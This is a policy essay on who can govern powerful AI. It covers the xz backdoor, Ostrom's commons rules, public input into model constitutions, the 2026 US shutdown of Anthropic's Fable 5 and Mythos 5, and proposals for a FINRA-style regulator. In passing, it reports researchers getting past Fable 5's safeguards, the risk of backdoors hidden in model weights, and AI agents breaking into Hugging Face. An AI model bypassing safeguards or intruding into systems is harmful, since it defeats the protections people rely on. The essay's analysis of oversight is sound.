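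Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz almost alone for years. In 2021 somebody calling themselves Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. The following year other accounts, probably fakes set up to help Tan, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By 2023 Tan was a co-maintainer.

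In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in xz. On some systems it let the attacker run any command through OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The code reached several test versions of Linux and one that openSUSE was already distributing to users, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in March, though he wasn't auditing xz. He was running small speed tests when he noticed that failed logins were using a lot of processor time, and he went looking for the reason (Alden, 2024, *How the XZ backdoor works*).

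In the xz case, openness helped people investigate the attack much more than it helped them notice it. Very few people were watching the code, and Collin and Tan had made all but 110 of the project's 2,657 recorded changes. Tan had also put part of the attack only in the packaged release files, not in the public code repository. Still, Freund could trace the problem without asking a company for permission, and other developers joined in as soon as he reported it.

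Linux distributors went back to older versions within days, and Collin removed the malicious code. Two open-source foundations warned other projects about similar takeover attempts. OpenSSH's developers later wrote a replacement for the component that had led some distributors to load xz into the login program. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has started paying some maintainers, though many small projects still depend on one tired volunteer.

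A community would find it harder to recover from a backdoor in a model, because nobody can read weights the way Freund read the code, or replace everyone's copies the way the distributors did.

### Ostrom's conditions

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that looked after shared pastures, forests and fisheries, often for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let villagers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tended to meet. The table applies them to a software project like xz and to weights a developer has already published.

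| Condition | Official version of a software project | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who can use the resource | Met for changes: maintainers decide who can make them | Not met: anyone can copy them |
| Rules that fit local circumstances | Met | Partly met: licences vary by model |
| Users help to make the rules | Partly met | Rarely met: the publisher usually writes the licence |
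| Monitoring | Partly met: changes are mostly public, but few people check | Not met: people run copies in private |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Met: from a rejected change to expulsion | Not met for copies people already have |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Partly met | Mostly not met: the last resort is a lawsuit |
| Authorities let the community organise itself | Met | Mostly met |
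| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Met where a foundation helps | Partly met: platforms add a layer |

Model weights fall furthest short of the conditions on limits, monitoring and penalties, and meeting the other conditions can't make up for that. A villager in Törbel could count a neighbour's cows, but BigScience can't count the copies of BLOOM or see what people do with them.

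The villagers also had a strong reason to enforce their rule, because an extra cow left less grass for everyone else. A model's users don't have that reason, because an extra download takes nothing from them. If somebody misuses the model, the victims will mostly be people outside the community, and its members may never hear about it.

A community has more control over what it hasn't given away. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence designed to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. A community could similarly keep a model's weights on its own servers and cut off anyone who broke its rules. The model would then be closed, although its owner would be more democratic than a company.

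### Asking the public to write the rules

Anthropic has tried letting the public write a model's principles. It trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method that teaches a model to follow a written list of principles, the constitution, and replaces much of the human feedback with AI feedback. In 2023 the company and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked Americans to propose principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, except that it left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

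The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They then used voting patterns to sort the participants into two opinion groups and scored each statement like this:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81, above the cut-off of about 0.72. One that 99% of group A but only 60% of group B supports scores 0.59 and would fail, even though about 85% of all participants would support it, because group A was nearly twice as large. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, but it gives no special protection to a minority too small to form its own group.

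Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two scored almost the same in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and language understanding (72.3% against 72.4%). Human raters found Anthropic's model slightly more harmless, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

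So a developer can use the public's principles without making its model less capable. But the experiment didn't measure how closely the model followed each principle, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this. Participants also didn't decide what to do when two principles conflict, which is where the hardest safety decisions arise.

The organisers also limited what the public could ask for. They didn't ask participants whether Anthropic should release the model, and they removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution can't give a model a way to report anything. Removing it was a sensible technical decision, but it meant participants could influence how a chatbot talks and not who monitors it.

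Anthropic later added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company drew on experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy for the much longer constitution it published in January 2026, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

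OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI says it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, and it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. No leading developer seems to have promised in advance to obey the result of a public exercise.

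### Giving the public binding power

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests using federal contracts to encourage developers to adopt constitutions chosen by members of the public. A hundred randomly chosen Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training, and select three constitutions. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures could submit constitutions for consideration. Federal contracts could then require developers to have trained their models on one of the three selected.

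Few large developers would want to lose that business, so the panel could have real influence. But the government would do the enforcing, and a developer that didn't sell to it could ignore the panel. Frazier would also have CAISI vet the candidates and the training material. This is reasonable, since a hundred ordinary people can't test a model themselves, but it would give officials considerable influence over what the panel chooses.

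*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang (2026), proposes an international citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. They argue that the AI race resembles a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, every hunter would rather catch a stag together than a hare alone, and goes for the hare only if they expect the others to give up. If the comparison is right, the competitors mostly need reassurance, which requires outside verification and a witness they all believe.

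Whether the assembly could slow the race depends on what the companies want. A company that would rather win the market than slow down with its rivals is still in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about those rivals won't change its decision. Even in a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same, the assembly would need evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the companies. It might be more credible than evaluators the companies had chosen, but it couldn't order anyone to stop.

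Hostile participants could also try to take over a public process. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constitution for national AI models that citizens would keep revising. Citizens would suggest changes, a smaller committee would deliberate on them, and the text would record persistent disagreements alongside the majority's version. In a computer simulation, the constitution remained stable when half the citizens were malicious, as long as three quarters of the committee acted in good faith.

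The attack on xz is a reason to worry about that condition. Tan spent years gaining one of the few trusted positions instead of trying to outvote the crowd. Xz had only two maintainers, including Tan, so only half of its "committee" was acting in good faith. A citizens' panel would need to protect how it selects members at least as carefully as how it votes. Random selection helps because an attacker can't earn a seat by doing useful work.

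### Apertus and Current AI

A public body can also pay for a model of its own. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, as one project of the Swiss AI Initiative. The initiative started in December 2023 with more than 10 million hours of GPU time, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, then gave it 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028 (*ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*), roughly what Meta spent on lobbying in 2025.

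Two EPFL professors and Imanol Schlag, a researcher at ETH Zurich, lead the Apertus project. They trained the model to follow a charter based on Swiss constitutional values. Schlag (2026) explains that other open-weight models judged Apertus's answers against the charter, without direct human feedback. So the values come from a democratic constitution, but researchers and AI models decide how to apply them.

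Apertus is a long way from the frontier. An engineer at Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap but still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Schlag says in the CSCS announcement (2026) that Apertus isn't meant to compete with frontier models. It has been used where privacy matters more than ability, such as for translating sensitive documents for the canton of Ticino.

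Because Apertus is behind the frontier, it adds little marginal risk. Researchers can also study how its training data shaped its behaviour, which they can't do with Claude or Kimi K3. But Swiss control of Apertus gives the public no say over more dangerous models. Catching up would take much more computing power, and Ibrahim reports that Apertus already uses a significant share of what Switzerland has for public use. A public laboratory that did reach the frontier would have to decide whether it was still safe to publish its model's weights.

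Current AI, a nonprofit launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, has more money. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* reports commitments of more than $400 million, including €100 million from France, and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. By July 2026 it had awarded its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations working on projects such as African-language datasets and tools for auditing AI systems.

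Martin Tisné founded Current AI and chairs its board. Its funders include Google and Salesforce, according to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). It would be awkward for Current AI to act as a guardian over Google's models while taking Google's money, even though a funder can't necessarily control what the organisation builds.

In July, Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that ten organisations built in seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, but according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, the university neither operates the chatbot nor manages its users' data. This division of labour is sensible, but a user harmed by the chatbot might struggle to work out which organisation was responsible.

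### Powers a community can hold

An open community can do some of a guardian's work well. Maintainers can set security standards for shared tools, and researchers can test open models and publish what they find. A representative group of the public can help decide questions of value, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit. None of these groups should be the only guardian against the most dangerous abilities, because much of the relevant testing involves secrets or months of specialised work.

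A community also has power over release, but only for its own models and only before it publishes the weights. BigScience could have voted to keep BLOOM private or to share it with a few researchers. A project that expected to build something dangerous could require such a vote in its rules, with a waiting period and a majority large enough that one infiltrator like Jia Tan couldn't decide the result.

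Once a model is published, a platform can police the copies it hosts, but it can't withdraw the rest. A community would also struggle to answer for harm, since volunteers rarely have the money to compensate victims, and the threat of a lawsuit might drive them away. A foundation could buy insurance for them, but an insurer would probably want to know who was using the model, and nobody would have that information.

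## Can governments be trusted with the power to stop a model?

A company can withdraw only its own models, but a government can order any developer within its jurisdiction to withdraw a model. The US government first used this power on a frontier model in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

### For and against public authority

The people a dangerous model might hurt often have no dealings with its developer. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, they endanger patients who never agreed to the developer's terms and can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription. Those patients can vote, however, and the officials they elect are responsible for their safety in a way that a company's directors aren't. A government can also bind a developer that refuses to join a voluntary pact, and it can fine or prosecute anyone who disobeys.

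Anthropic accepts this argument. On the night of the shutdown, it wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

One argument against trusting governments with this power is that officials often depend on developers to tell them what a model can do. Another is that legislatures are slow. A government might also use the power to punish a company it dislikes. And it has a conflict of interest, because it wants powerful AI for its own soldiers and spies and may object to safeguards that get in their way.

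Congress still had no law on frontier models in 2026, but slowness was not the main problem. The executive branch took only three days after Fable 5's launch to get it shut down, partly because it had no set procedure to follow.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The first clash, in February, was over a developer having too many safeguards. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its reasons were partly technical. Dario Amodei told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

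The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on the government. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods, and take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

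On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that this was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which an official had written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, based largely on what the company had said in the press. Lin also found that officials should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before they acted.

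The federal appeals court in Washington came to the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation, which the Pentagon had made under a second statute. It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block military work. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

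The majority held that urgency excused the lack of a prior hearing, because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), which criticizes the ruling, warns that a contractor might now count as a "risk" merely because it could withhold its service. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

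The Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, as Lin acknowledged, and an army has good reason not to buy a model that might refuse an order. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by ending the contract. The wider ban punished a company for keeping a safeguard, as a warning to others. Critics of public authority fear this kind of punishment when the government responsible for guarding AI safety is also a customer.

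### The June shutdown, day by day

Relations between the administration and Anthropic had improved by the spring, then worsened again over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for the suspicion. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government systems, was already pushing for emergency export controls.

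On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AISI and others tested these safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the company also says it had the US government's explicit approval to launch.

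On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy first mentioned it on a White House call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says instead that Amazon was answering a request for feedback. Amazon develops its own models, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it seems unlikely that it was trying to get rid of a competitor.

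On Friday 12 June senior officials met in the morning and then tried to reach Amodei. Two officials said he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company says he was on the phone within 75 minutes. In three calls Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and didn't unlock the model's full hacking ability. The officials had shown Amazon's findings to the NSA and felt they had proof.

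The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same ability, and who would decide when Fable 5 could return.

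### Two accounts and little published evidence

David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, said that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials had imposed the controls reluctantly (Fortune (2026)). He said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first called it "not a real issue".

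Anthropic denies refusing to resolve the problem. It says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It also argues that no developer can make safeguards that are impossible to bypass.

The government published no technical evidence for its decision. Anthropic published technical evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce one working demonstration of an attack, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could produce the same one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5. Three less capable models also found the same flaws as Fable 5.

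If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran them itself and had billions of dollars at stake, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the tests. The officials' best reply is that the gap in the safeguards was more worrying than the first outputs it allowed. Fable 5 without safeguards is in effect Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can outperform all but the most skilled human security experts. That was a good reason to demand a quick investigation, but a weaker one to demand safeguards that nobody could bypass, as officials reportedly did, because no model on the market would have met that standard.

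### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Yet the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including people with no connection to those services.

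It's also doubtful whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the user gets only answers. Commerce's own export bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which implies that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

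Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the possible defence that foreign users could copy the model's abilities by distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States don't cover the version of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

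Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing controlled items, which could cover a model's answers about hacking. He thinks the legal basis was at least plausible, and much better than the one for the Pentagon's designation, but he still calls the letter "standardless".

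No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after the controls ended, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic waited six months for a full judgment on the Pentagon's designation. At that speed, a court can correct a long ban but not one that ends within three weeks. Commerce also remains free to send the same letter again.

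### The conditions of return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). These partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the danger depends on who uses a model as well as what it can do.

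Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, Commerce's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department had shut down a model over safeguards its own experts rated highly.

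The other conditions went well beyond repairing a filter. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious use of the two models, and to work with the government on releasing future ones. Commerce kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. In its own post, Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, and computing power for their research.

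Most of the precautions Anthropic promised are sensible, and it says it was already taking some of them. But it made the promises while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market, and they bind only Anthropic. A dispute over one flaw gave officials a lasting say in its releases, under terms that no legislature had debated.

### Requests with a threat behind them

Ten days before the directive, the executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary pre-release testing. After the shutdown, however, administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order.

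Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export bureau, told a House hearing in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they don't follow the order's process (S&P Global (2026)). A developer that has heard this can hardly treat the process as optional. Within days of the shutdown, Kahn (2026) concluded in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had a licensing regime it didn't want to admit to.

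OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next test. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI said it had previewed the model for the government and would limit the launch, as officials had asked. It called the limit short-term and said such restrictions shouldn't become the "long-term default" (Cravath (2026)). The deeplearning.ai article *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the preview as government-mandated and dates the wider release to July.

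The government handled GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. It raised its concerns before the launch, so no customer lost a product they relied on, and the delay lasted weeks. But it didn't publish the standard that OpenAI had to meet, so other developers couldn't learn from the case how to pass.

In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the development of new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

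Secrecy may well be right while engineers repair a broken code. But the NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, so a weakness in a widely used code is a threat it should help to fix and also an opportunity it might want to keep. Outsiders can't tell from a private request which of these purposes the agency is pursuing. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

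| Government action | Legal basis | Standard the company had to meet | Rules or discretion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation, February and March | Two procurement statutes | Definitions in the statutes | Rules, which one court says officials broke and another says they followed |
| Executive order, 2 June | Presidential authority | Classified tests of hacking ability | Rules on timing, discretion on which models count |
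| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive, 12 June | Export law, through a private letter | None published | Discretion |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | A request | None published | Discretion, with OpenAI's agreement |
| Cryptography pause, reported in December | A request | None reported | Discretion, but the companies announced no pause |

### How much can the public testers do?

Officials with this much discretion need good technical advice. Three public bodies could supply it, but they differ greatly in money and power.

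| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year, by its own account in 2025 | Slightly more than a sixth of AISI's | Part of the European Commission's |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 125 in 2025, by the Commission's count |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements with five American developers | Can demand documents and run evaluations |
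| Work so far | Flaws that developers list in their safety documents; published tests of open models | More than 40 assessments by spring 2026; a joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI | First requests for information, in August 2026 |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can order a model off the EU market |

AISI has the strongest record of finding flaws, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with CAISI showed that public testers can work quickly.

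The AI Office has the powers that AISI lacks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for a company with a turnover of €50 billion would be €1.5 billion, a sum any board would take seriously. But the Office's staff also have to administer the rest of the AI Act, and many are lawyers and policy specialists. The Office buys some of its technical expertise from evaluators such as METR. Its enforcement powers only began in August, so nobody yet knows how well it would judge a disputed case like Fable 5.

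In the United States, the power to stop a model belongs to the export bureau, which doesn't evaluate models. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable 5, he replied that this was CAISI's job. The bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase is about twice AISI's annual budget, though it would also cover chips and every other controlled export. An administration that wanted better decisions about models could pay for a lot of testing with a small part of that money.

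### Competence, fairness and due process

The June officials had reason to worry about a model with Mythos 5's abilities, and their pressure got a flaw fixed. They were much less competent at judging how serious the flaw was. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", but he confirmed that it had no interagency review and said the rules didn't require one. CAISI might have found out whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done by reviewing the same evidence, even over a weekend. If they could, officials could have asked for the new filter without the shutdown.

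The government's record on fairness is poor, though it doesn't prove a vendetta. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Sacks and a White House official denied any connection with that quarrel, and the NSA's concerns about Mythos were real. Still, the president has insulted Anthropic and a court has found that the government retaliated against it, so the company can't be expected to take the denials on trust. The government could most easily have answered the suspicion by publishing its standard and applying it to GPT-5.5.

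Due process doesn't always require a hearing first. If a model is helping attackers break into banks, a government should stop it and argue afterwards. But urgency is a poor excuse for still having no hearing a week later, and Anthropic never got one before anyone independent of the people who issued the order. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. A bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

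On this record, governments should have the power to stop a model, but the American executive hasn't shown that it can be trusted to use it without published standards and a quick appeal. Careless use also weakens the power, because customers who fear a shutdown can instead download an open-weight model, which no government can then switch off. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France suggested that Europeans wouldn't buy American models if they feared that Washington might "flip the switch".

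## What kind of regulator would be hardest to capture?

A regulator can end up serving the companies it oversees or the politicians who appoint its leaders, and protecting it from one group often exposes it to the other. If Congress funds the regulator, politicians can cut its budget when it annoys them. Industry funding prevents a hostile president from cutting off its money, but the companies might do so instead.

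As of December 2026, designs for a regulator differ in who writes the safety standard, who tests models, who can block them, who pays and who is exempt. We can compare them using a hypothetical small developer called Larch, which has $40 million in yearly revenue. It spends $100 million a year on research, mostly investors' money, and publishes the weights of all its models. It trained its new model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nobody at Larch has noticed that this model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

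### A FINRA for AI

American stockbrokers answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It inspects its member firms, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Few brokers can stay in business after FINRA expels them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA and can change or delete its rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

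On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for AI. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the leading AI companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. It would use capability benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, then test those models, with help from government laboratories on national security. At first, companies would volunteer their models at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, the government could make them compulsory for any model a company wanted to distribute in the United States.

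Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a version that would report to the SEC. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a clear path to compulsory rules.

Opponents of licensing fear a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments where Americans queue for driving licences. David Sacks has generally opposed anything resembling licensing, but Kahn reports that even he saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation. A private body might well be faster. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, which a private body could pay but Congress in practice doesn't let civil servants earn. But a developer that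 needed the body's approval to sell a model would still have to wait for it, and a start-up could run out of money just as quickly waiting for a private body as for a government agency.

Thomas also thinks a president would find a private board harder to control. Since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president has been able to dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would let only the board remove its own members, and would give independent members two or three more seats than industry. (FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry.) After the shutdown of Fable 5, resistance to presidential control is a serious argument for a private regulator.

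His method of choosing the independent members is weaker. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. The companies would respect those chosen, but they could also reject anyone they feared. Thomas expects the body to enforce its rules partly because members will want their rivals scrutinised. That would keep the inspectors busy, but because each rule costs some companies more than others, members could also push for enforcement to raise their rivals' costs.

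Thomas would fund the body by charging the companies that supply computing power, within limits set in the statute. These suppliers would pass the cost on to their customers, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its share. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further. They would allow no industry money for defining what counts as safe, though AI companies could pay for shared testing tools. Multi-year agreements would tie that money to evaluators' access, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either.

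### What FINRA's record suggests

FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of leniency. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but according to SLCG Economic Consulting, it labelled none in the first year, though at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it has a reason to look for bad brokers, but it used public records that FINRA could have checked just as easily.

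In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) is more worried about the government gradually taking over. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and punishments. The SEC also influenced them through informal pressure. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, an appeals court found that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case.

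An AI body could face the same pressure sooner, since blocking one model might cost a company billions of dollars. Courts have let private bodies help regulate as long as public officials keep the final authority. Frazier argues that this creates a dilemma, because a loosely supervised private body has public power without enough accountability, while a tightly supervised one ends up with the approvals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

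Frazier accepts that some of the SEC's expansion was justified. If your main fear is capture by industry, the drift towards government control looks like an improvement. But it counts against Thomas's argument, because a president who couldn't dismiss the private board could still control the agency that approves its rules.

Frazier would divide the work among several private bodies. One might test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the health department. CAISI would set the thresholds and a minimum standard for everyone. The private bodies would develop and run the tests. Either only a federal agency could suspend a model, or a suspension would take effect only after prompt independent review. This would make it harder for one company to capture the whole system. It would also mean more paperwork for a developer like Larch, whose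 general-purpose model might need to satisfy several bodies.

### Amodei's aviation model

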